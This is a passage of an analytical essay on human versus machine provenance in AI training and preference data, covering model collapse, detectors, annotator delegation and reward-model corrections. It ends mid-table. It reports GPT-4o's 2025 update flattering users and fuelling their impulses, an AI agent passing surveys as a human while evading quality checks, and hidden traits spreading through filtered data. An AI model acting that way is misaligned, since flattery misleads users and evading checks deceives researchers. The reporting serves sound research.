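$$p \sim \text{Beta}\big(2mq,\; 2m(1-q)\big), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{2m+1}}.$$

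If half of human texts recommend compromise and each round includes one human text, every value of *p* from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The model has not collapsed, but its share is almost no guide to the human share. The problem is worse for less common views. If 10% of human texts express a view, the model will express it less than 1% of the time in nearly half of all rounds.

With 1,000 human texts a round, the standard deviation for an evenly split view falls to 1.1 percentage points. The formula depends on the number of human texts, not their share of the training set, because it assumes that models copy their training data without bias. If the models have a consistent bias, as in the compromise example, the share matters too.

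In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) analyze models that copy imperfectly because of training errors or the temperature setting, which can make a model's likely outputs even likelier. They conclude that a guarantee against collapse requires more human data than earlier work implied, because that work used a misleading measure of distance. If there are 10,000 possible outputs, and people choose evenly among one half while a model chooses evenly among the other, the straight-line distance between the two distributions is only 0.02, although they share no outputs. Marchi and colleagues instead use a measure that gives such a pair the largest possible distance.

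For a model with *n* possible outputs, the older measure suggests that the error stays around 1/*n* if the ratio of human to machine data grows in proportion to *n*. With the new measure, the ratio has to grow faster than $n^{2.5}$. No developer could achieve that for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a much lower ratio might also work.

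These two results are compatible because one concerns whether any variety survives and the other concerns how closely a model must match the human distribution, though the term "model collapse" covers both. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a survey that found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error compared with training on real data alone to the loss of rare cases. Even under one definition, the human share needed probably varies by use, since *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task. The source of the data also matters. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources.

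### Redrawing the training set with a detector

A developer who doesn't know which texts are human can use a detector to favor those more likely to be. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector on text from ten domains and 27 language models. Its AUC was 0.943 on domains and GPT-4 text that were not in its training data. They then calibrated its scores with the aim that, for example, about 80% of the documents it rates as 80% likely to be machine-written really are.

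If $q_i$ is the estimated probability that a machine wrote document *i*, the chance of drawing that document for the new training set is

$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1-q_j)^b}.$$

With *b* = 1, a document's weight would be proportional to its probability of being human-written. Drayson and colleagues set *b* to about 7.5, based on the detector's best cut-off of 0.8674. They intended this to offset the detector's tendency to label text machine-written, but it also makes the selection much stricter. A document with a 10% chance of being machine-written gets about 84 times the weight of one with a 50% chance. With *b* = 1, it would get less than twice the weight. Human texts that look somewhat machine-written therefore rarely enter the new set.

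The pool combined Wikipedia passages with continuations that earlier generations of the model had produced. The researchers drew one and a half times as many documents as the pool contained, using each at most ten times. In every generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 (117 million parameters) or SmolLM2 (360 million). The table compares the last generation's perplexity with that of a model trained on the whole pool.

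| Model and method of choosing words | Reduction when a third of the pool was human | Reduction when half of the pool was human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 50 likeliest tokens | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-2, all tokens | 7.4% | 25.7% |
| SmolLM2, 50 likeliest tokens | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2, likelier tokens favored | 3.1% | 1.5% |

The 25.7% reduction is an outlier. Most of the reductions are modest because the uncorrected models had not deteriorated much. In another test with a pool that was one-third human, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 31.8 without resampling and to 29.7 with it. In the SmolLM2 tests that favored likelier tokens, resampling lowered a score for similarity to human text by 10% and 13% in two of the three mixtures.

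Models trained on text resampled from an even mix of human and machine writing did better than models trained on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the mixed pool was twice the size of the human collection, and they drew one and a half times as many documents as the pool held, which made the resampled training set three times the size of the human collection. They do not say whether they enlarged the human-only training set to match, so some of the gain may have come from longer training.

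### Filtering for variety

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested a filter that ignores who wrote a text and measures only how repetitive it is. For each word position *i*, the filter finds the length $\Lambda_i$ of the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier in the document. Repetitive text has longer matches and therefore a lower score:

$$\hat{H}_K = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}.$$

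Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own writing for six generations. Each generation wrote 80 documents, and the next trained on 40 of them. Choosing the most varied 40 instead of a random 40 led to 42% more distinct three-word phrases, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition. A filter based on the model's own uncertainty about each word made no significant difference to any of these measures.

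The filter slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. The documents it selected at the start averaged 3.98 bits a word. By generation six, the model's documents averaged 1.43 bits a word with the filter and 0.79 without it. On one test of general ability, commonsense sentence completion, accuracy fell from 73% to about 65% with or without the filter. Two other tests showed no significant decline.

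Scoring a document takes less than a hundredth of a second and needs no language model, so the filter would be practical for very large collections. But it would keep a lively machine-written post and discard a dull one written by a person, so it can preserve variety of wording without making the training set any more organic. The experiment included no human text, so it could not test whether the filter recovers any.

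It is unclear how well these results apply to frontier models. The largest language model in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, and most of the tests fine-tuned an existing model on a small dataset. Frontier developers pretrain on trillions of tokens by many authors and models, including human drafts that a chatbot has polished. A detector may miss more of that text than of GPT-2's continuations. Drayson and colleagues also cite work suggesting that collapse is more pronounced in larger models. The experiments measured prediction error and the quality and variety of the writing, so they don't show whether the range of human opinions survived.

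### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A model can also pass on a preference through text that doesn't express it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number in the required format and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

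The effect appeared mainly when the model that wrote the data (the teacher) and the model that learned from them (the student) shared the same base model. A short calculation shows why. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$. If *J* describes how small changes in the parameters affect the outputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta\varepsilon J^{T}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

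$$\Delta \cdot \eta\varepsilon J^{T}J\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. This argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the same change in outputs can then correspond to unrelated changes inside each model.

A developer's own past outputs therefore carry a special risk. If a company builds several versions of a chatbot from one base model, text from an older version could pass on traits that no reader or content filter would notice. A detector of machine-written prose might catch a forum post, but a list of numbers contains little it could detect. Text from another company's model is less likely to pass on hidden traits, though it can still spread openly stated opinions.

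### Training on the answers that users pick

Machine-written text on the web is not a random sample of what models produce. The tenant posted two paragraphs she liked and left out the rest. Her choice contains information about her preferences, even though the chatbot wrote the words.

Ferbach and colleagues studied this process in 2024, in *Self-consuming generative models with curated data provably optimize human preferences*. Each round, a model generates several outputs, users pick the ones they prefer, and the next model trains on the picks. As Zhang and colleagues summarise the result in their paper on human curation, the model's outputs can converge to those that users reward most highly on average. The usual model of a pick extends Bradley-Terry to *K* options with scores $r_k$:

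$$P(\text{pick } s) = \frac{e^{r_s}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r_k}}.$$

Suppose a chatbot gives blunt and conciliatory answers equally often, and users who see one of each pick the conciliatory answer 73% of the time. If the next model trains only on winners from random pairs, 62% of its answers will be conciliatory. After five such rounds, the figure is 93%. Users would still pick the blunt answer in 27% of mixed pairs, but the model now gives one only 7% of the time.

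Training on the answers users pick can have the same effect as deliberately optimising for their preferences, even if the developer never builds a reward model. The end result doesn't show how strong those preferences are, because mild and strong preferences lead to the same result at different speeds. The picks also provide no information about answers the model never offered. The process has a clear target only if preferences stay fixed while the model changes.

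A simplified version of an example from Zhang and colleagues shows how training on answers users pick can move a model away from what they prefer when models also train on each other's outputs. Users of chatbot A pick warm answers, which also tend to be short. Training on more of these picks makes A's answers one unit warmer and one unit shorter. Chatbot B trains on A's answers, and the shorter text makes B 1.5 units colder. A then trains on B's answers, takes on their coldness, and ends up half a unit colder than it started, although its users consistently picked warmth.

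The researchers tested this with two image generators, one whose simulated users liked warm colors and one whose users liked cool colors. They raised the share of picked images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60%, which lowered the share of real images from 50% to 40%. The model's score with its own users rose when 30% or less of its synthetic images came from the other model, and fell when that share was higher. The share of real images dropped by the same amount in every setting, including those where the score rose.

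A test with two small language models did not reproduce the effect. One summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, probably because the training texts were so different from the test texts. For now, the evidence that picked data can backfire comes from theory, simulations and image models. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the damage is limited if the share of real data stays above a certain threshold. The gap between such a model's final score with its users and that of a model trained only on real data is then at most proportional to the synthetic share.

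## Do the judgements in human preference data come from humans?

Some of the people developers pay to compare answers ask a chatbot to choose for them. In the earlier example, a fifth of the labellers doing this was enough to bias the reward model.

### How common is delegation?

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early and very high estimate of how often crowd workers submit machine-written text. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and on others by ChatGPT. It labelled 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries (33% to 46%) as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Keystroke records gave some support, since the stricter threshold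 flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. But the sample was small, and the task was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

The closest evidence on preference annotation itself comes from journalism. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Mercor, which employs some of these contractors, says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. These reports don't show what share of contractors use AI, because dismissals depend on how hard a company looks. Labels can also be worthless even when humans produce them. Cox spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

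*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) measured much more directly how often paid study participants use ChatGPT to produce their answers. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over time. About 68% of the participants had used it this way at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

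More than half of the assisted submissions involved an attitude, preference or other personal judgement, and about half involved a choice, rating or other fixed-format answer. Workers risked little by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the chat showed that the study banned AI.

If 1% of preference labels came from a chatbot that always picked the conciliatory answer, that answer would win 50.5% of comparisons in the evenly split example, and the reward model would fit a gap of only 0.02. But preference annotation may not resemble the average Prolific study. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Because a few workers account for most of it, a dataset from a few dozen annotators could contain almost no delegation or a great deal. Sehgal and colleagues also saw only ChatGPT histories, although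 three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month.

Crowdworkers' use of language models varies widely by platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same five-minute privacy survey on Prolific and MTurk in 2025, with about 50 people on each. Copy-and-paste records and participants' own admissions suggested that 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the MTurk participants had used a language model for written answers. It is unclear whether they also used one for the multiple-choice questions. Across the main versions of the survey, only 67% of the suspected users passed a comprehension question that three leading chatbots all answered correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else. Some of the suspected users probably answered without reading the question or asking a chatbot.

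### Surveys that nobody answers

An AI agent can also complete a whole survey by itself. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood tested one whose answers were coherent and plausible enough to pass for a person's. It evaded a wide range of data-quality checks 99.8% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025). A coherent answer is therefore no longer good evidence that a person gave it.

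Westwood's experiment did not measure how many such respondents there are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Later studies found few AI respondents on the better platforms. For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave the same tests to 211 people in person and to samples from seven platforms. At least one of the five best tests flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6% of the Prolific sample and 41% of the MTurk sample. Some of the online flags are probably false alarms, since the tests also flagged people tested in person. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots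 infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detection tool.

### What a click reveals

The text detectors described earlier rely on wording, but a click to choose between two answers produces no text. A record that an annotator preferred answer A looks the same whether she read both answers or asked a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot always picks A for a certain pair, and 54% of people judging for themselves also pick A. Flagging everyone who picked A would catch every delegated label but also 54% of the human ones. A developer could also ask for a written reason, which a detector could analyze. But an annotator might choose an answer herself and use a chatbot only for the explanation, or let the chatbot choose and write the explanation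 herself.

Records of what people do on the page also detect AI use better in writing tasks than in clicking tasks. Typing records were the best single test in the seven-platform study, where they flagged nobody in the in-person group and every commercial AI agent that had only basic instructions. But an annotator who chooses a response by clicking leaves no typing to record. Xu and Malkin found that suspected users of language models clicked the mouse about as often as other people. The suspected users took a median of about 10 minutes over the survey, against 6 for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. A rule against suspiciously fast work could easily miss them. They switched browser tabs more often, but enough other people also switched tabs to make this sign unreliable on its own.

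Blocking copy and paste had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a language model, and 29% of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, say that live sessions in which people answer aloud offer the highest level of verification, though they take far more staff time. This supervision addresses delegation to chatbots during the session, but it doesn't remove the effect of chatbots the annotator used beforehand.

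Repeating some of the pairs is an unreliable way to find annotators who are not really judging, because honest people are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. A chatbot could well be more consistent than that, in which case removing inconsistent annotators would keep those who delegate their judgements to one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators also flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

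Asking annotators to confirm their choices may not help either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferred answers, and the usual reward model tests did not reveal the resulting damage to the labels.

### Looking for the chatbot's preferences

Delegation is easier to detect when one person has labelled many pairs. Suppose honest annotators agree with a particular chatbot on 80% of pairs, while the chatbot agrees with its own earlier choices on 95%. Over 200 pairs, an honest annotator would match the chatbot about 160 times, and someone who delegated every judgement to it would match about 190 times. The standard deviations are about six and three matches, so the two are easy to tell apart.

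Someone who delegates a tenth of her labels would match the chatbot's labels about 163 times, which is well within the normal range for an honest annotator. Partial delegation may be common, since 40% of the assisted submissions found by Sehgal and colleagues contained only one exchange with ChatGPT. An honest annotator could also happen to prefer the same responses as the chatbot. Removing her would make the remaining labels differ from the chatbot's more than people's judgements really do.

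*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for how well an annotator agrees with other people after accounting for the chatbot's choices. The developer first labels the pairs with a chatbot and groups them by label. Within each group, the score is the rate at which the annotator agrees with another annotator on the same pair, minus the rate at which her answer to one pair matches the other annotator's answer to a different pair.

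If the chatbot picks A for 100 pairs and two honest annotators each pick A for 70 of them, the annotators' answers to different pairs match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If their answers to the same pair match 72% of the time, the score is the difference, 0.14, because both have noticed things that the chatbot's labels do not capture. An annotator who copies the chatbot picks A every time, so she matches an honest colleague 70% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, and her score is zero.

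The researchers tested this on 10,461 real comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some annotators with simulated ones. Some simulated annotators copied GPT-4, some answered at random and others mostly gave the most common label. The score had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four other methods.

The conditions were favorable, though, because the simulated delegators copied GPT-4 on every pair and the developer's comparison labels also came from GPT-4. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that the method's main assumption generally holds when the developer uses the same model as the delegators, but in practice a developer may not know which model that is. Some of the original annotators scored below the average simulated cheater. Undetected cheating or difficult pairs could be part of the reason, but people with unusual tastes would also tend to score low, and a filter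 based on this score would remove their preferences from the data.

### Correcting labels known to come from AI

The problem is easier when the developer knows which labels came from an AI. Many developers now use a language model to judge answers because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. These judges are systematically biased, for example toward longer answers and toward whichever answer comes first. Comparing a judge's choices with a small sample of human labels can show how far the two differ.

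Suppose an AI judge prefers answer A in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the AI prefers A in 61% and people prefer it in 54%. The AI favors A by 7 percentage points too much, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%. In general, with *N* pairs that only the AI has labelled and *n* that people have labelled too, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Z}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat{Z}_j - Z_j),$$

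where $\hat{Z}$ is the AI's label and $Z$ the human one, with 1 for A and 0 for the other answer. The structure is the same as in the doubly robust estimator for film ratings, which also uses a small amount of trusted data to correct a model's guesses. In a Bradley-Terry model, the correction reduces the gap in scores from 0.49 to 0.20.

If the AI and the people disagree on a fifth of the 500 pairs, the standard error is

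$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.20 - 0.07^2}{500}} \approx 0.020,$$

or about two percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the human sample, so labelling another 10,000 pairs with the AI would hardly help. The 500 human labels alone would give 54% with a standard error of 2.2 points, which means that the 10,000 AI labels add about as much precision as 100 more human ones. If the two disagreed on only 10% of pairs, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points. At 30% it would be 2.5 points, worse than ignoring the AI.

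Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this correction to training. They start with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model fits a label. Their corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\hat{Z}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\left[\ell(\hat{Z}_j) - \ell(Z_j)\right].$$

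The weights $w_j$ are needed when the answers that people judged came from a different model than the answers that only the AI judged. Each weight is the probability of generating that pair of answers in the AI-labelled data divided by its probability in the human-labelled data. As with inverse propensity scoring, the weighting fails if some answers in the AI-labelled data could never have appeared in the human-labelled data.

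To test the method, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in existing preference datasets to stand in for AI labels, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a second test, they used a small model as the AI judge and a larger one in place of the humans. The table gives each trained model's win rate against reference answers at a low temperature.

| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | All true labels |
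|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, flipped labels | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, flipped labels | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, two models as judges | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss in the tests with flipped labels, but random flips simulate a biased judge poorly. They pull a 54% preference towards 50%, whereas a real judge might push it to 61%. The last test had a more realistic judge but no human labels, and language models decided the winners in all three tests. The results therefore don't show how well the method corrects a real AI judge's labels towards people's preferences.

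### When the human sample is delegated too

The correction treats the 500 human labels as the truth. Suppose some of the annotators secretly use the same AI judge, and it repeats its earlier choices. The measured gap between the AI and the "humans" then shrinks, and so does the correction:

| Share of the 500 labels delegated | Apparent human preference for A | Corrected estimate | Standard error |
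|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 55.0% | 2.0 points |
| A fifth | 55.4% | 56.4% | 1.8 points |
| Half | 57.5% | 58.5% | 1.5 points |
| All | 61.0% | 62.0% | 0.5 points |

With full delegation, both sets of judgements come from the same AI and match perfectly, so the correction disappears. The standard error also falls, so the estimate looks most precise when it is furthest from the truth. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "circular validation" for this kind of check, in which one AI's output is used to validate another's. If the annotators used a different chatbot that preferred A in 70% of the pairs, the "corrected" estimate would be 71%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 62%.

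Showing annotators the AI's label before they choose can cause a milder version of the same problem. *Modernizing Ground Truth* cites evidence that people become less accurate when they first see an incorrect AI label, so annotators should judge the pairs without seeing the AI's choices.

The correction needs only a few hundred human labels, so a developer can realistically collect them under supervision. At two minutes a pair, 500 pairs would take annotators about 17 hours. The corrected figure would estimate what people like those annotators prefer now, including any preferences they have picked up from chatbots.

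## Can feedback from a deployed chatbot's users be corrected?

Chatbot companies also collect judgements from their own users. These users aren't paid for their judgements, so they have little reason to get them from another chatbot, and they know better than an annotator whether an answer solved their problem. But they can react only to answers the deployed model gave, and most answers get no explicit reaction. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the usual share of answers that get one at 0.5% to 5%.

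A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment, but most other reactions are ambiguous. If the tenant copies the chatbot's letter, she probably found it useful, but she may also be satisfied after only reading it. If she edits the letter, her version is still influenced by the draft. She may ask for a new answer because the old one was bad or because she is curious about alternatives, and a long conversation may mean that she is enjoying herself or that the chatbot still hasn't understood the question.

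Users' messages also contain feedback. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people who mostly asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length when judging answers in other conversations. The priorities they stated in general terms added no detectable information. Requests for shorter or more detailed answers still depend on the deployed model, because someone who asks for a shorter letter may like long letters but find this one too long. The study detected requests for more detail from 24% of participants and requests for brevity from 7%, but with a wordier chatbot, requests for brevity could well have been more common.

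### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

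OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so the new signal based on that feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the feedback signal may have been only part of the cause.

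OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and, starting Monday, spent about a day restoring the previous version.

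An A/B test normally assigns people to versions at random, so the new version can't look better merely because it attracted people who are easier to please. Here users apparently did prefer the new version, but their preference was a poor guide to whether it was good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should be a better measure of whether advice worked out, but a longer period also gives the chatbot more time to change what satisfies people.

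### Why the right weights are hard to find

Even without flattery, feedback can mislead because satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and half of them satisfy the user. If satisfied users click thumbs-up 10% of the time and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 2% of the time, the company gets 50 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so 83% of the feedback is positive. If the company knows the two response rates, it can correct for them with inverse propensity scoring, counting each thumbs-up 10 times and each thumbs-down 50 times. That gives 500 of each, for an estimated satisfaction rate of 50%.

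A film site can log the probability that its recommender showed a film. A chatbot company has no such log here, because the user decides whether to respond, and that decision depends on the satisfaction that the company is trying to measure. The same 60 clicks fit very different situations:

| Answers that satisfy | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Clicks per 1,000 answers |
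|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1.25% | 50 up, 10 down |
| 50% | 10% | 2% | 50 up, 10 down |
| 83% | 6% | 6% | 50 up, 10 down |
| 95% | 5.3% | 20% | 50 up, 10 down |

The true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 5% to 99%. The company can measure how often people respond to each kind of question and use those rates to weight the responses, but if the response rate is 6% for every kind, all the weights are equal and the estimated satisfaction rate stays at 83%. Better features help only as far as they predict which users were satisfied.

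Morandi and Viswanathan make the same point about each topic of conversation, where the company observes two counts but has to estimate three unknowns. They tested possible solutions on answers that GPT-4 had scored, 62.5% of which counted as good. Their simulated users were up to ten times as likely to respond to a bad answer as to a good one, the opposite of the example above. Only 26% of the feedback was positive. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimated share of good answers to 38%.

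Adding rough prior knowledge about users gave a closer estimate of 55%, with a 95% credible interval from 38% to 72%. The prior knowledge was that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. But the result depends on this assumption about response rates. When the simulated users responded equally often to good and bad answers, plain weighting was almost exact, while the model with prior knowledge was off by 12.5 points. If the company in the 1,000-answer example assumed that dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to respond, it would estimate a satisfaction rate of 93%, which is worse than making no correction.

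A good fit to the feedback doesn't show that the assumption is right. Two of Morandi and Viswanathan's models predicted the observed clicks about equally well, although one missed the true rate by 26 points and the other by 8.

The company could instead ask a random sample of users whether the answer satisfied them. If it asked 400 people and all of them replied, about 200 would say yes, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The company could then work out that the response rates behind its ordinary clicks were about 10% and 2%. If some people ignored the question, the results would again be biased, though less than the clicks. For example, if 60% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users replied, 60% of the replies would be positive, even though only 50% of users were satisfied.

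### CausalRM

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a reward model on clicks, copies and upvotes. The method corrects for feedback that doesn't match what the user thought, and for the uneven chance of getting any feedback. Reward models of this kind usually score a single answer as satisfying or not, because users of a real product seldom compare two answers side by side.

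Mistaken feedback includes slips such as hitting the wrong thumb. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a satisfied user's feedback is recorded as negative, and $\nu$ the chance that a dissatisfied user's is recorded as positive. CausalRM models these errors and changes the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on error-free feedback. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later method from an overlapping team, write out a correction of this type. If $\ell_1$ is the loss when the correct label is positive and $\ell_0$ the loss when it is negative, a recorded positive gets the loss

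$$\tilde{\ell}_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

and a recorded negative gets

$$\tilde{\ell}_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

The subtracted terms cancel the average effect of the errors. For a satisfied user, the first loss applies with probability $1-\mu$ and the second with probability $\mu$, so the $\ell_0$ terms cancel on average, leaving exactly $\ell_1$. The same arithmetic corrects for a text detector's mistakes. If half of 1,000 users are satisfied, $\mu$ is 5% and $\nu$ is 15%, the company records 550 positives. The correction (0.55 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.15) then recovers the true share of satisfied users, 50%.

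The next step is to estimate each answer's propensity $\hat{p}_i$, the probability that a user gives feedback on it, and to weight by its inverse. In its simplest form, a loss with both corrections is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{o_i\,\tilde{\ell}_i}{\hat{p}_i},$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the user gave feedback on answer *i* and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{\ell}_i$ is the corrected loss for that feedback. The two corrections need each other, because weighting magnifies mistakes. If one of the 50 satisfied users in the earlier example hits the wrong thumb, her click counts 50 times instead of 10, and the estimated satisfaction rate falls from 50% to 47%.

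Both corrections also need numbers that the feedback doesn't supply. Pan and colleagues note that error rates that vary from answer to answer generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so CleanRM uses a small set of trusted labels. Somebody has to decide which labels to trust. In one of their examples, a chatbot can offer either practical help or sympathy, and they treat practical help as the true preference and a choice of sympathy as potential noise. Some people really do prefer sympathy, and this correction would remove their organic preference.

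CausalRM reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a chatbot handles harmful requests. These gains don't measure how well the method recovers the views of real users. CausalRM was tested on three public datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which human annotators, language models or both rated the answers. None of them records whether users chose to give feedback. A related paper that used the same three datasets had to simulate that choice, so CausalRM presumably did too.

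Simulated bias is easier to undo, partly because each answer in these datasets has one fixed label. If the text of an answer determines whether it satisfies the user, a good enough model can learn from the text how likely feedback is, and weighting then works. With real users, the same letter may please one tenant and annoy another, and a model can't tell from the letter which of them would stay silent.

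The datasets also seem to have unusually few labeling errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software that flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the labels in these three as doubtful, compared with 39% and 48% in two other datasets with human labels. Some of the flagged labels may reflect honest disagreement, but a method that works when 6% of labels are wrong might not work when 40% are.

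### Learning from copies alone

Many records contain no negative feedback. A company can see that someone copied an answer, but it can't tell whether someone who didn't copy it was dissatisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, a method for such data.

ImplicitRM divides cases into four groups, according to whether the user was satisfied and whether she was inclined to act. Only satisfied users who were inclined to act leave a copy. The other three groups look the same in the data. If *s* is the estimated probability that an answer satisfies and *t* the estimated probability that the user is inclined to act, the chance that an uncopied answer was satisfying anyway is

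$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{s(1-t)}{1-st}.$$

Suppose 60% of answers satisfy the user. For factual questions, where satisfied users often copy the answer (*t* = 0.9), an uncopied answer has only a 13% chance of having satisfied the user. In casual conversation, where satisfied users rarely copy (*t* = 0.1), the chance is 57%. ImplicitRM trains on each uncopied answer as partly positive and partly negative in these proportions, uses the result to improve its estimates of *s* and *t*, and repeats the process.

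Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But we can estimate only the product of *s* and *t* from the copies. If users copy 20% of a certain kind of answer, it may be that 40% of the answers satisfy them and half of the satisfied users copy, or that 80% satisfy them and a quarter of the satisfied users copy. Swapping the estimates of *s* and *t* would not change how well they fit the data, so something else has to determine which is which. The proof also assumes that, for a given answer, satisfied users are no more likely to act than dissatisfied ones. The thumbs example violates this assumption, because satisfied users there were five times as likely to respond.

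The researchers compared several methods by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
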